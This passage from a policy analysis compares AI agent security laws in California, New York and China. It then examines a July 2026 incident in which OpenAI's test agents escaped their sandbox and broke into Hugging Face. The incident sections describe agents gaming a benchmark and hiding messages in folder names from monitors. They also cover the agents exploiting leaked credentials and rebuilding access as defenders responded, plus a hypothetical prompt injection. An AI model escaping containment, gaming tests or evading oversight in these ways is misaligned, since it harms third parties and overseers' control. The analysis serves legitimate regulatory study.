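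If an engineer copies the weights to a test server with only one of the two required approvals, the developer has violated its framework, even if nobody steals the weights and the engineer deletes the copy two days later. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If managers who know about the copy later publish a statement that the company followed all its security rules, that could be a second violation, because the Act prohibits materially false statements about compliance. The developer would not have to report the copy to Cal OES if nobody was hurt.

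Suppose that two people properly approve the copy and thieves then steal it through an unknown software flaw. The developer has kept its promise about approvals, and if it also applied the NIST controls, it has not breached the framework. The theft counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the same theft within five days.

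This arrangement gives companies a reason to make vague promises. An investigator can easily check whether two people approved a copy, but would struggle to prove that a company failed to take "appropriate measures", so a cautious lawyer will prefer the second wording. New York partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. In both states, a company can redact details that would help a thief, as long as it explains the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. Such redactions are sensible, but they may prevent outsiders from knowing exactly what the company promised.

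Federal guidance can become binding in a similar way. Either state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as its own. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document satisfies the state's reporting rules, but violates state law if it fails to meet the document's standards. A voluntary NIST guide could therefore become enforceable through state penalties if its reporting standards were strict enough and the state designated it.

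*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the general approach. Under this approach, companies design the safeguards because they have most of the technical knowledge, and public bodies check their claims. According to the report, the law should also produce evidence for better rules later. Some of the report's contributors and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or Cal OES.

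The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this criticism. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

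### SB 53's first year

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation in February 2026. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards, even though the model had reached the "high" level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report (Fortune, 2026).

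The dispute shows how hard the law is to enforce when the company being judged also wrote the rule. If a court accepts a company's later explanation of an unclear sentence, the company can in effect revise its promise after the release. If the court reads the sentence strictly, other companies will probably promise less. No court appears to have considered the question, and California seems to have taken no public enforcement action under SB 53 in 2026.

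The number of incidents developers have reported is also unknown, because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law and Cal OES does not have to publish anonymized totals until 2027. State officials said the July intrusion into Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law than the earlier bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

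Legislators introduced two much stricter bills on 7 December. Under AB 1, evaluators chosen by the state would oversee large developers, and Cal OES could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27 would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power among safety, research and customers, and would let Cal OES limit the share used for frontier research, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses both bills but calls SB 27 far more aggressive and expects some very good objections to its main provisions.

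### What the laws leave out

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties on deployers unless they also train frontier models. The laws don't regulate, for example, how much access a hospital gives an agent to patient records, or whether a company lets its AI office assistant pay invoices unsupervised. They also usually don't cover a start-up that builds such an assistant on another company's model.

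The thresholds also exclude many developers. A company that trains a very capable model with less than 10^26 operations has no obligations under either law, however dangerous its agents are. A computing threshold lets a company tell in advance whether it is covered, but it becomes a poorer guide to danger as training grows more efficient. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would then have to act on them.

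The biggest gap for agent security is the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Most attacks on computer systems don't injure anyone. An agent could break into a company's network, copy its customer database and shut down its website for a week without causing a critical safety incident, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion or the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The high threshold keeps Cal OES from receiving large numbers of minor reports, but the office may also learn nothing from the smaller failures that come before a catastrophe.

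Even when a developer must report an incident, neither law requires it to tell the victim. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government and to state bodies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which could arguably include foreign ones. A victim in Australia, for example, might therefore have to wait for California to inform the federal government first.

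### Can Washington override the states?

In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The federal government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or put enough financial pressure on the state that it changes the law. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act soon after the order.

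Congress can override conflicting state law by passing a valid statute, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably suspend most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since their duties fall on developers. In exchange, the largest developers would be audited twice a year. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

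Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It is stricter than either state's law in one respect. Under the bill, any theft of a frontier model's weights or any loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither proposal, and nobody had formally introduced the Great American AI Act. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. For now, SB 53 remains in force and New York's law is due to take effect on schedule.

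Supporters of a single national rule want to spare developers from having to meet different requirements in each state, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) presents the FRONTIER Act in these terms. A developer usually trains a model once and offers it in every state, so the strictest state can set policy for the whole country. Federal agencies also have intelligence on foreign attackers and established contacts with other governments, which a state emergency office mostly lacks. For incidents that cross borders, these federal resources are a better argument for a national rule than the cost of paperwork.

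The two states' laws still differ fairly little, because New York copied so much from California. A developer that can report within 72 hours can easily meet a 15-day deadline. The argument that state laws create a patchwork would become much stronger if California passed SB 27 and began limiting research that other states allowed.

The states' best argument is that they have passed laws and Congress has not. A three-year freeze would suspend existing duties in exchange for federal ones that might start late or prove weaker. Singer and colleagues add that federal lawmakers can learn what works from California's experience. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, as it did with medical records privacy. Developers would still face several sets of rules, however.

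## China's cybersecurity law and its technical standards

China has no general AI statute like the EU's. Instead, it has a cybersecurity law, narrower rules for particular kinds of AI service, and technical standards that supply the detail. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a targeted rule for each new technology or risk and leave the rest to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. No binding Chinese rule yet deals specifically with the security of AI agents, so they fall mostly under rules for networks and chatbots.

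### From the law down to the test

The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and its first amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. It binds "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services on one. This covers practically any company with an office system. According to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), network operators must keep network logs for at least six months, deal promptly with flaws and intrusions, and report incidents. Companies that supply network products or services must fix security flaws as soon as they discover them, and tell users and the authorities.

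The amendments added an article on AI that promises state support for research and computing power, along with stronger risk monitoring. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, reads it as a statement of principle that imposes no direct duty on most companies. The amendments also raised fines, which matters more. Fines for an operator that neglects its security duties start at RMB 10,000 (about $1,500) and can reach RMB 10 million if the consequences are exceptionally severe. The authorities can also fine the responsible managers up to RMB 1 million each. Even the top fine is small for a large platform, and regulators' main leverage over an AI company is their power to keep its service off the market.

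China marks mandatory national standards "GB" and recommended ones "GB/T". The Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet the mandatory standards. One of these specifies how services must label AI-generated content, and labelling was a main reason for stricter AI enforcement this year, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Many standards from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, are only recommended. They include its basic safety requirements for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025 and which a commercial catalogue lists as *GB/T 45654-2025*.

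A chatbot company still can't easily ignore recommended standards. Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI (reproduced in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law) requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The article does not specify what a good assessment contains. TC260 provided criteria in a February 2024 technical document, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Companies were to assess themselves against these criteria when they filed and submit the results. The recommended standard grew out of that document and, according to its introduction, supports filing, testing and evaluation. A company may choose not to follow it, but would then have to apply without the evidence that the regulator expects.

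The standard sets numerical thresholds, which the EU's requirement of "appropriate" cybersecurity lacks. According to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a company must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. These risks concern what a model writes. The standard also calls for regular checks for software flaws and for backdoors in the model, but it sets no limit on how often an attacker may succeed in hijacking an agent. The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in China, so a firm does not need to go through filing for an office assistant that it runs for its own staff.

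TC260 produced the technical document about seven months after the government issued the Interim Measures, whereas the EU was still waiting for its harmonised standards for high-risk AI five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. One reason may be that the drafters of the Chinese standard included state bodies with an interest in enforcement as well as companies. The national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the police ministry helped write it, alongside Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. However, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the more demanding provisions while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

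### Reporting an incident within hours

The national measures on incident reporting have applied since 1 November 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), they add grades, recipients and deadlines to reporting duties under three existing laws, but create no new substantive duties. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), based the grades on another recommended standard, so companies must now apply its categories even if they never adopted the standard.

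An incident can reach a grade in several ways, including through economic loss or a threat to national security. Two of the simpler measures are the number of people who lose an essential service and the number whose personal information leaks:

| Grade | People who lose an essential service | People whose personal information leaks | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | More than 10 million | 100 million or more | Yes |
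| Major | More than 1 million | 10 million or more | Yes |
| Relatively large | More than 100,000 | 1 million or more | Yes |
| General | Fewer | Fewer | No |

Some of the criteria concern propaganda more than security. Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that an incident reaches the top grade if illegal or harmful information stays on the homepage of a provincial government site for six hours.

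The deadline depends on who runs the affected network, as Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) and the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* explain:

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Next step for the top two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | The department that protects its sector, and the police | 1 hour | They tell the national authorities within 30 minutes |
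| Central government body | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours | The office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
| Any other network operator | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The office tells the CAC within 1 hour |

Suppose a grocery-delivery company in Hangzhou uses an agent to maintain its ordering system. The agent follows a hidden instruction in a supplier's document and locks the order database. Engineers find that 60,000 customers cannot order. This counts as a general incident, which the company does not have to report. Two hours later, the number has reached 150,000. Because shopping is listed as an essential service, along with water and electricity, the incident is now classed as relatively large, and the company has four hours to report it to the provincial office.

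Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* finds no express rule on when the four-hour reporting period begins, but expects it to run from when the operator becomes aware of the incident. A cautious company would count from nine o'clock and report by one. The draft measures gave ordinary companies only one hour, according to Mondaq's *China Releases Final Measures on Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*.

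If the outage spread to 12 million people, the incident would move to the top grade and the provincial office would have to alert the CAC within an hour of receiving the report, but the company's own deadline would stay the same. If the agent worked for a power company that counts as critical infrastructure, and it cut power to 150,000 homes, the company would have one hour to report the incident and would also have to tell the police. If an assistant forwarded a few hundred invoices to a thief, the incident would normally stay in the lowest grade, regardless of how many firms were deceived in the same way.

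The first report must describe the affected system, the harm and the response. It must also give a preliminary cause and any leads on the attacker, the attack route and the vulnerability, but a company that does not know these yet can send them within 24 hours. A full analysis follows within 30 days of resolving the incident. The Hangzhou engineers can report the incident before they know whether an attacker instructed the agent or it made an error on its own, because the measures cover harm from attacks, human actions and technical faults. This is an advantage over NIST's guidance, which treats the two cases as different kinds of incident.

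The measures also help with evidence by requiring network operators to include a term in their contracts that obliges security and maintenance providers to notify them of incidents and help with their reports. This would often cover an agent's vendor if it maintains the system, but might not cover a company that only supplies the model. Operators that took precautions and reported properly may receive a reduced penalty or none, while late or false reports that cause serious harm bring heavier penalties.

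These duties apply more clearly to the victim of an agent than to the company that deployed it. If the delivery company's agent broke into a competitor's network, the competitor would clearly have an incident to report, but the delivery company might not. The Cybersecurity Law separately prohibits intrusions, and the amendments extended its coverage of conduct abroad, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains. A foreign developer whose agent endangers Chinese networks can face liability, and if the consequences are severe, the police ministry can freeze the developer's assets.

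### The 2026 documents on agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two economic ministries issued China's first policy on agents, the Implementation Opinions. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives their definition of an agent as a system capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the Opinions in full. They divide decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorization, and those an agent may make alone. Users keep the final say over all of them. The Opinions do not specify which category covers a payment to a new supplier, which a firm would want to know.

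The Opinions also propose different treatment by sector. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where companies may use agents and could require filing, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. As in the EU, an assistant used for office work would get light treatment even if it had access to a firm's bank account.

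The Opinions are best read as instructions to the ministries, because they set no fines or starting date and much of the text directs officials to "explore" or "encourage" something. They will bind companies once regulators turn them into filing rules or mandatory standards. The Opinions list healthcare, transport, media and public security as areas for mandatory standards.

In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats to agents and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years, including one on security testing. Chinese authorities had already issued several warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the report as a move from such warnings towards a more systematic approach. (Concordia AI, the consultancy that produces the newsletter, has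 joined the committee's AI safety group.) The first national standard for connecting agents followed in June. It provides for what Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, calls a digital ID card. Cao describes the standard as a guideline, so companies can presumably decline to follow it for now.

Chinese technology companies have also joined two voluntary pacts on AI agents. Baidu and other internet companies signed one in July on how agents handle personal information, as TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports. The other, from November, covers security defences and ways to verify agents, and its 20 founding organisations include Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. A research institute under the industry ministry led this second pact, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy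 Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Because of that link to the ministry, its signatories have more reason to comply than most companies that sign a pact, and later rules may resemble its text.

One set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026, binds some products that companies call agents. It requires services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as AI companions, to protect minors and intervene when a user is in danger. Productivity assistants are exempt. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that, before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps. The rules have little to do with security, but no voluntary document on agents has had such a quick and visible effect.

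The courts may matter more to victims. In autumn 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A company that sells a highly autonomous agent would therefore find it harder to blame the customer.

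### What officials and scholars say it is for

In a published interview about the Opinions, a CAC official said that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorized operations and loss of control, so the government had to pursue development and security together. The government wants more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. When the CAC published the draft incident-reporting rules in 2023, it said their purpose was to reduce the losses and harm that incidents cause, China Daily reported.

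Chinese scholars disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law in addition to its existing rules and standards. A group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page basic law in April 2026 that would leave the detail to later regulations. Two articles in state media that month argued against a comprehensive law, one of them saying that conditions were "not ripe" because fixed rules would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Geopolitechs also reports that Chinese experts commonly argue that fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access. The American escapes of summer 2026 count against this view, since those agents reached systems they had no permission to enter.

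### What outsiders can see and take home

China's authorities may soon know more about agent incidents than their counterparts elsewhere, but outsiders will learn little of it. The reporting measures do not require anyone to publish anything, even totals. The Cybersecurity Law also makes it risky for others to publish such information. Anyone who publishes information about vulnerabilities, attacks or intrusions must follow state rules, and a serious violation can bring a fine of up to RMB 1 million and the closure of a website. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and the law allows officials to use what they learn only for cybersecurity. But a foreign victim of the same attack has no right to be told what was reported, and researchers cannot check whether the one-hour and four-hour reporting deadlines lead to faster repairs.

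Chinese law also limits the data that foreign companies can send abroad when they investigate an incident. Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal information and important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending any abroad. Other companies must meet the conditions of the Personal Information Protection Law before they export personal information. Cybersecurity Help's *China mandates one-hour reporting for major cybersecurity incidents* reports that the authorities penalised Dior's Shanghai branch for sending customer data overseas. The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval.

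An agent's logs are full of such data, because they record the emails and customer files it read. If an attacker compromises an agent at the Shanghai subsidiary of a London firm, the subsidiary may have to give the provincial office its leads on the attacker before investigators in London can lawfully open the logs. The firm can reduce the problem by analysing the logs in Shanghai and exporting only a timeline, the attacker's hidden instruction and the sequence of tools the agent used. This is often enough to repair the agent, but it is less useful for tracing an attacker across several countries, because matching one session to another may depend on account details that the firm had to remove.

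## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. For about a week, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked another company. The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing evidence, apparently without help from any regulator.

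### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model that it never meant to release. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then entered Hugging Face's systems by using credentials that its users had left exposed online and exploiting further flaws in those systems.

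According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and took a limited amount of other private data. They went from one server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so even a notification sent at a 24-hour deadline would have come too late to stop them.

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack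 on Hugging Face could not improve their scores. The attack was specification gaming, like the gym assistant's interference with a waiting list, but these agents could do far more damage.

### Two investigations of one attack

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker and says it has told law enforcement | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
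| 19 | | Receives an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacts Hugging Face and recognises the connection |
| 21 | | Publicly states that its models carried out the intrusion |

Hugging Face had the better record of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events and concludes that an autonomous agent system was responsible. But the company did not know which model the agents used. It could have been a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, initially assumed from the attack's sophistication that it came from a leading AI lab. Although this was a good guess, nobody could have acted on it.

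The agents took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used it as a base for the intrusion into Hugging Face. They also moved data through public websites for sharing text or taking screenshots of web pages. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* adds that they changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed one path.

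Hugging Face's investigators found two clues to the source of the intrusion, but neither established who was responsible. One was the network name of OpenAI's package service, which might have meant that OpenAI's own agents had broken in, that an intruder was using OpenAI's network, or that somebody had planted the name to mislead. The other was an account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The account belonged to someone whose password had leaked, so finding its owner would have identified another victim.

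OpenAI could resolve that uncertainty because its records tied the agents to particular test runs. It also had the agents' message board and stored files. But it could not see inside Hugging Face's systems, and at first it had no reason to connect an intrusion there with its own tests.

OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, six days after the last recorded activity at Hugging Face. The technical report treats those attacks as separate from the events that led to the intrusion. If the agents had stopped all activity on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look for them.

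While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in the storage account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face also recognised the storage account and the network name. Although any one of these matches could have been a coincidence, together they were strong evidence that the incidents were the same.

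The credentials happened to leave the same unusual text in both companies' records, which is what Chocron and colleagues want planted codes to do. But they assume that the victim knows which vendor to ask. Without that knowledge, Hugging Face would have had to send its evidence to every large developer and hope that each one searched its logs. Instead, OpenAI called Hugging Face. Because OpenAI had both trained the model and run the agents, it did not have to ask another firm for evidence.

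Safeguards on commercial AI models also slowed Hugging Face's own work. When it gave the models the attack log to analyze, the safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it.

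### When did OpenAI know?

OpenAI became aware of its role in the intrusion on 20 July, and most reporting deadlines would run from that date. But its staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier.

In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down the package service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

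OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board, but it concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. None of these events was an attack on Hugging Face's systems like the one that followed, so they probably would not have started a legal deadline for reporting that attack. A drawback of deadlines that depend on awareness is that a company whose teams do not share what they know may get more time to report than one whose teams do.

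OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring of its agents' written reasoning. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitoring. The alert of 27 June also reached people who could have stopped the test, but they let it run.

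In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had also used exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, two of them only to read what was there. It also reported a few more accounts accessed in other tests and promised to keep notifying the owners of the services. Hugging Face had a security team that could detect and reconstruct the attack, but the owner of a single account might never have found out without OpenAI's message.

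The public also depended on what the companies chose to publish. A week after OpenAI accepted responsibility, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account and OpenAI had published seven bullet points. Forlini (2026) complained about the difference in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate review of the models' behaviour the same day.

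### Article 55 and the research exemption

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is the rule most likely to have required OpenAI to tell an authority. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due by 25 July.

Such a report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but not to the victim. So even if Article 55 had applied in full, Hugging Face would still have depended on OpenAI choosing to contact it.

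The main legal dispute is whether the Act applied. It does not cover research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that led the attack, and the intrusion happened during a test. On a plain reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty under Article 55 to report what that model did.

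One of three possible answers to this is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. A company can hardly describe a test of a model already on sale as testing before release. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards, which no customer could buy, and that the research model did most of the damage. The Act does not specify how different a test version must be to count as another model.

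A second answer is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents entered Hugging Face's real servers. This argument seems the weakest of the three. In the Act, such testing means that a company deliberately tries out a system outside the laboratory to see how well it does its job, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the laboratory.

The third concerns risk assessment, and officials appear to take it seriously. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. On this view, OpenAI would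 have broken the law by preparing poorly, and the intrusion is evidence that it did so.

A lawyer for OpenAI would answer that the duty applies only to models the Act covers, so if the research model falls outside the Act, the risks of developing it do too. The Commission could try to avoid this objection by asking how OpenAI assessed the risks of running GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards off, which would be a narrower but safer case.

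Both sides also have a reasonable policy argument. Article 55 requires developers to test their models, including by attacking them, and it would be odd if the law did not also cover whether agents can escape from these dangerous tests. But a company that expects a fine when a test goes wrong may run easier tests or record less. Regulators could reduce that risk by penalising companies for weak containment and late reports, but not for tests that merely reveal a dangerous ability.

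### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers began on 2 August, about three weeks after the intrusion. The intrusion was an example of both "loss of control" and "cyber offense", which the Commission listed, as its powers began, among the systemic risks that the rules address, according to Fortune (2026).

The Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the recipients. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five days earlier she had said the first requests were going to developers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of.

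Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. A company risks little by leaving gaps in a voluntary disclosure, but the AI Act is binding and allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

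The requests were for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Whether EU organisations were affected matters because the Act deals with risks at Union level, and Hugging Face is an American company, though Europeans also use it.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". The AI Office has made no public finding against either company, and Nemko Digital points out that a request for information is not a finding.

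If an investigation leads towards a fine, OpenAI would probably argue that the Commission cannot penalise conduct that ended before 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on any weakness in containment that lasted beyond that date, or on the company's answers in October.

The Commission has moved slowly compared with the incident. The companies established who was responsible within four days of Hugging Face's disclosure, but nearly five months after the disclosure, the Commission was still deciding whether to open a case.

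### SB 53 and the missing injury

California's SB 53 avoids the European dispute over research because it expressly covers models that a developer uses only in-house. But its definition of a critical safety incident excludes nearly everything that happened in July. The agents' escape does not qualify as a loss of control under the law because nobody died or was injured. It also caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that would make it a catastrophe.

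The law's fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, comes closer. The agents got around controls and put messages in folder names, where OpenAI's staff were unlikely to look. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not help OpenAI, since ExploitGym tests hacking. But finding an unexpected way to pass messages is not necessarily deception, and the attorney general would also have to prove the increase in catastrophic risk that the definition requires.

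State officials judged that the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, though OpenAI may still have to discuss it in its regular summaries of risks from internal use. Officials could receive such a summary long after the victims needed help. New York's RAISE Act would not have required a report either, even if it had been in force, because its definitions are nearly the same.

### A lawsuit from somebody else

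Computer crime law fits the harm better because it prohibits entering other people's systems without permission. However, it does not generally require intruders to disclose what they did, and liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended.

A California court may soon have to consider how this applies to agents. On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes LASST as a public interest law group. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. It has worked closely with OpenAI since the incident and received access to OpenAI's models for defensive security work, so it has less reason to sue than a company with no ties to OpenAI would.

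Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on two provisions. California's computer crime statute makes it illegal to "knowingly and without permission" access a computer system or cause someone else to access one. A section of the Civil Code, in effect since January 2026, prevents a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST argues that OpenAI developed and deployed these agents and is responsible for them.

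The new section removes one excuse, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. The hardest part is likely to be proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly", because its staff did not know about the intrusion while it was happening. LASST could point to the warnings of May and June, after which OpenAI continued testing agents that it had reason to know could reach the internet. It might also point to the recorded reasoning of one agent, which called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized". Courts normally look for knowledge in a company's people, and it is an open question whether a sentence written by its software can count as the company's knowledge.

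LASST also has to show that it has the right to sue. The computer crime statute lets the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data bring a civil suit, but the agents did not attack LASST. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

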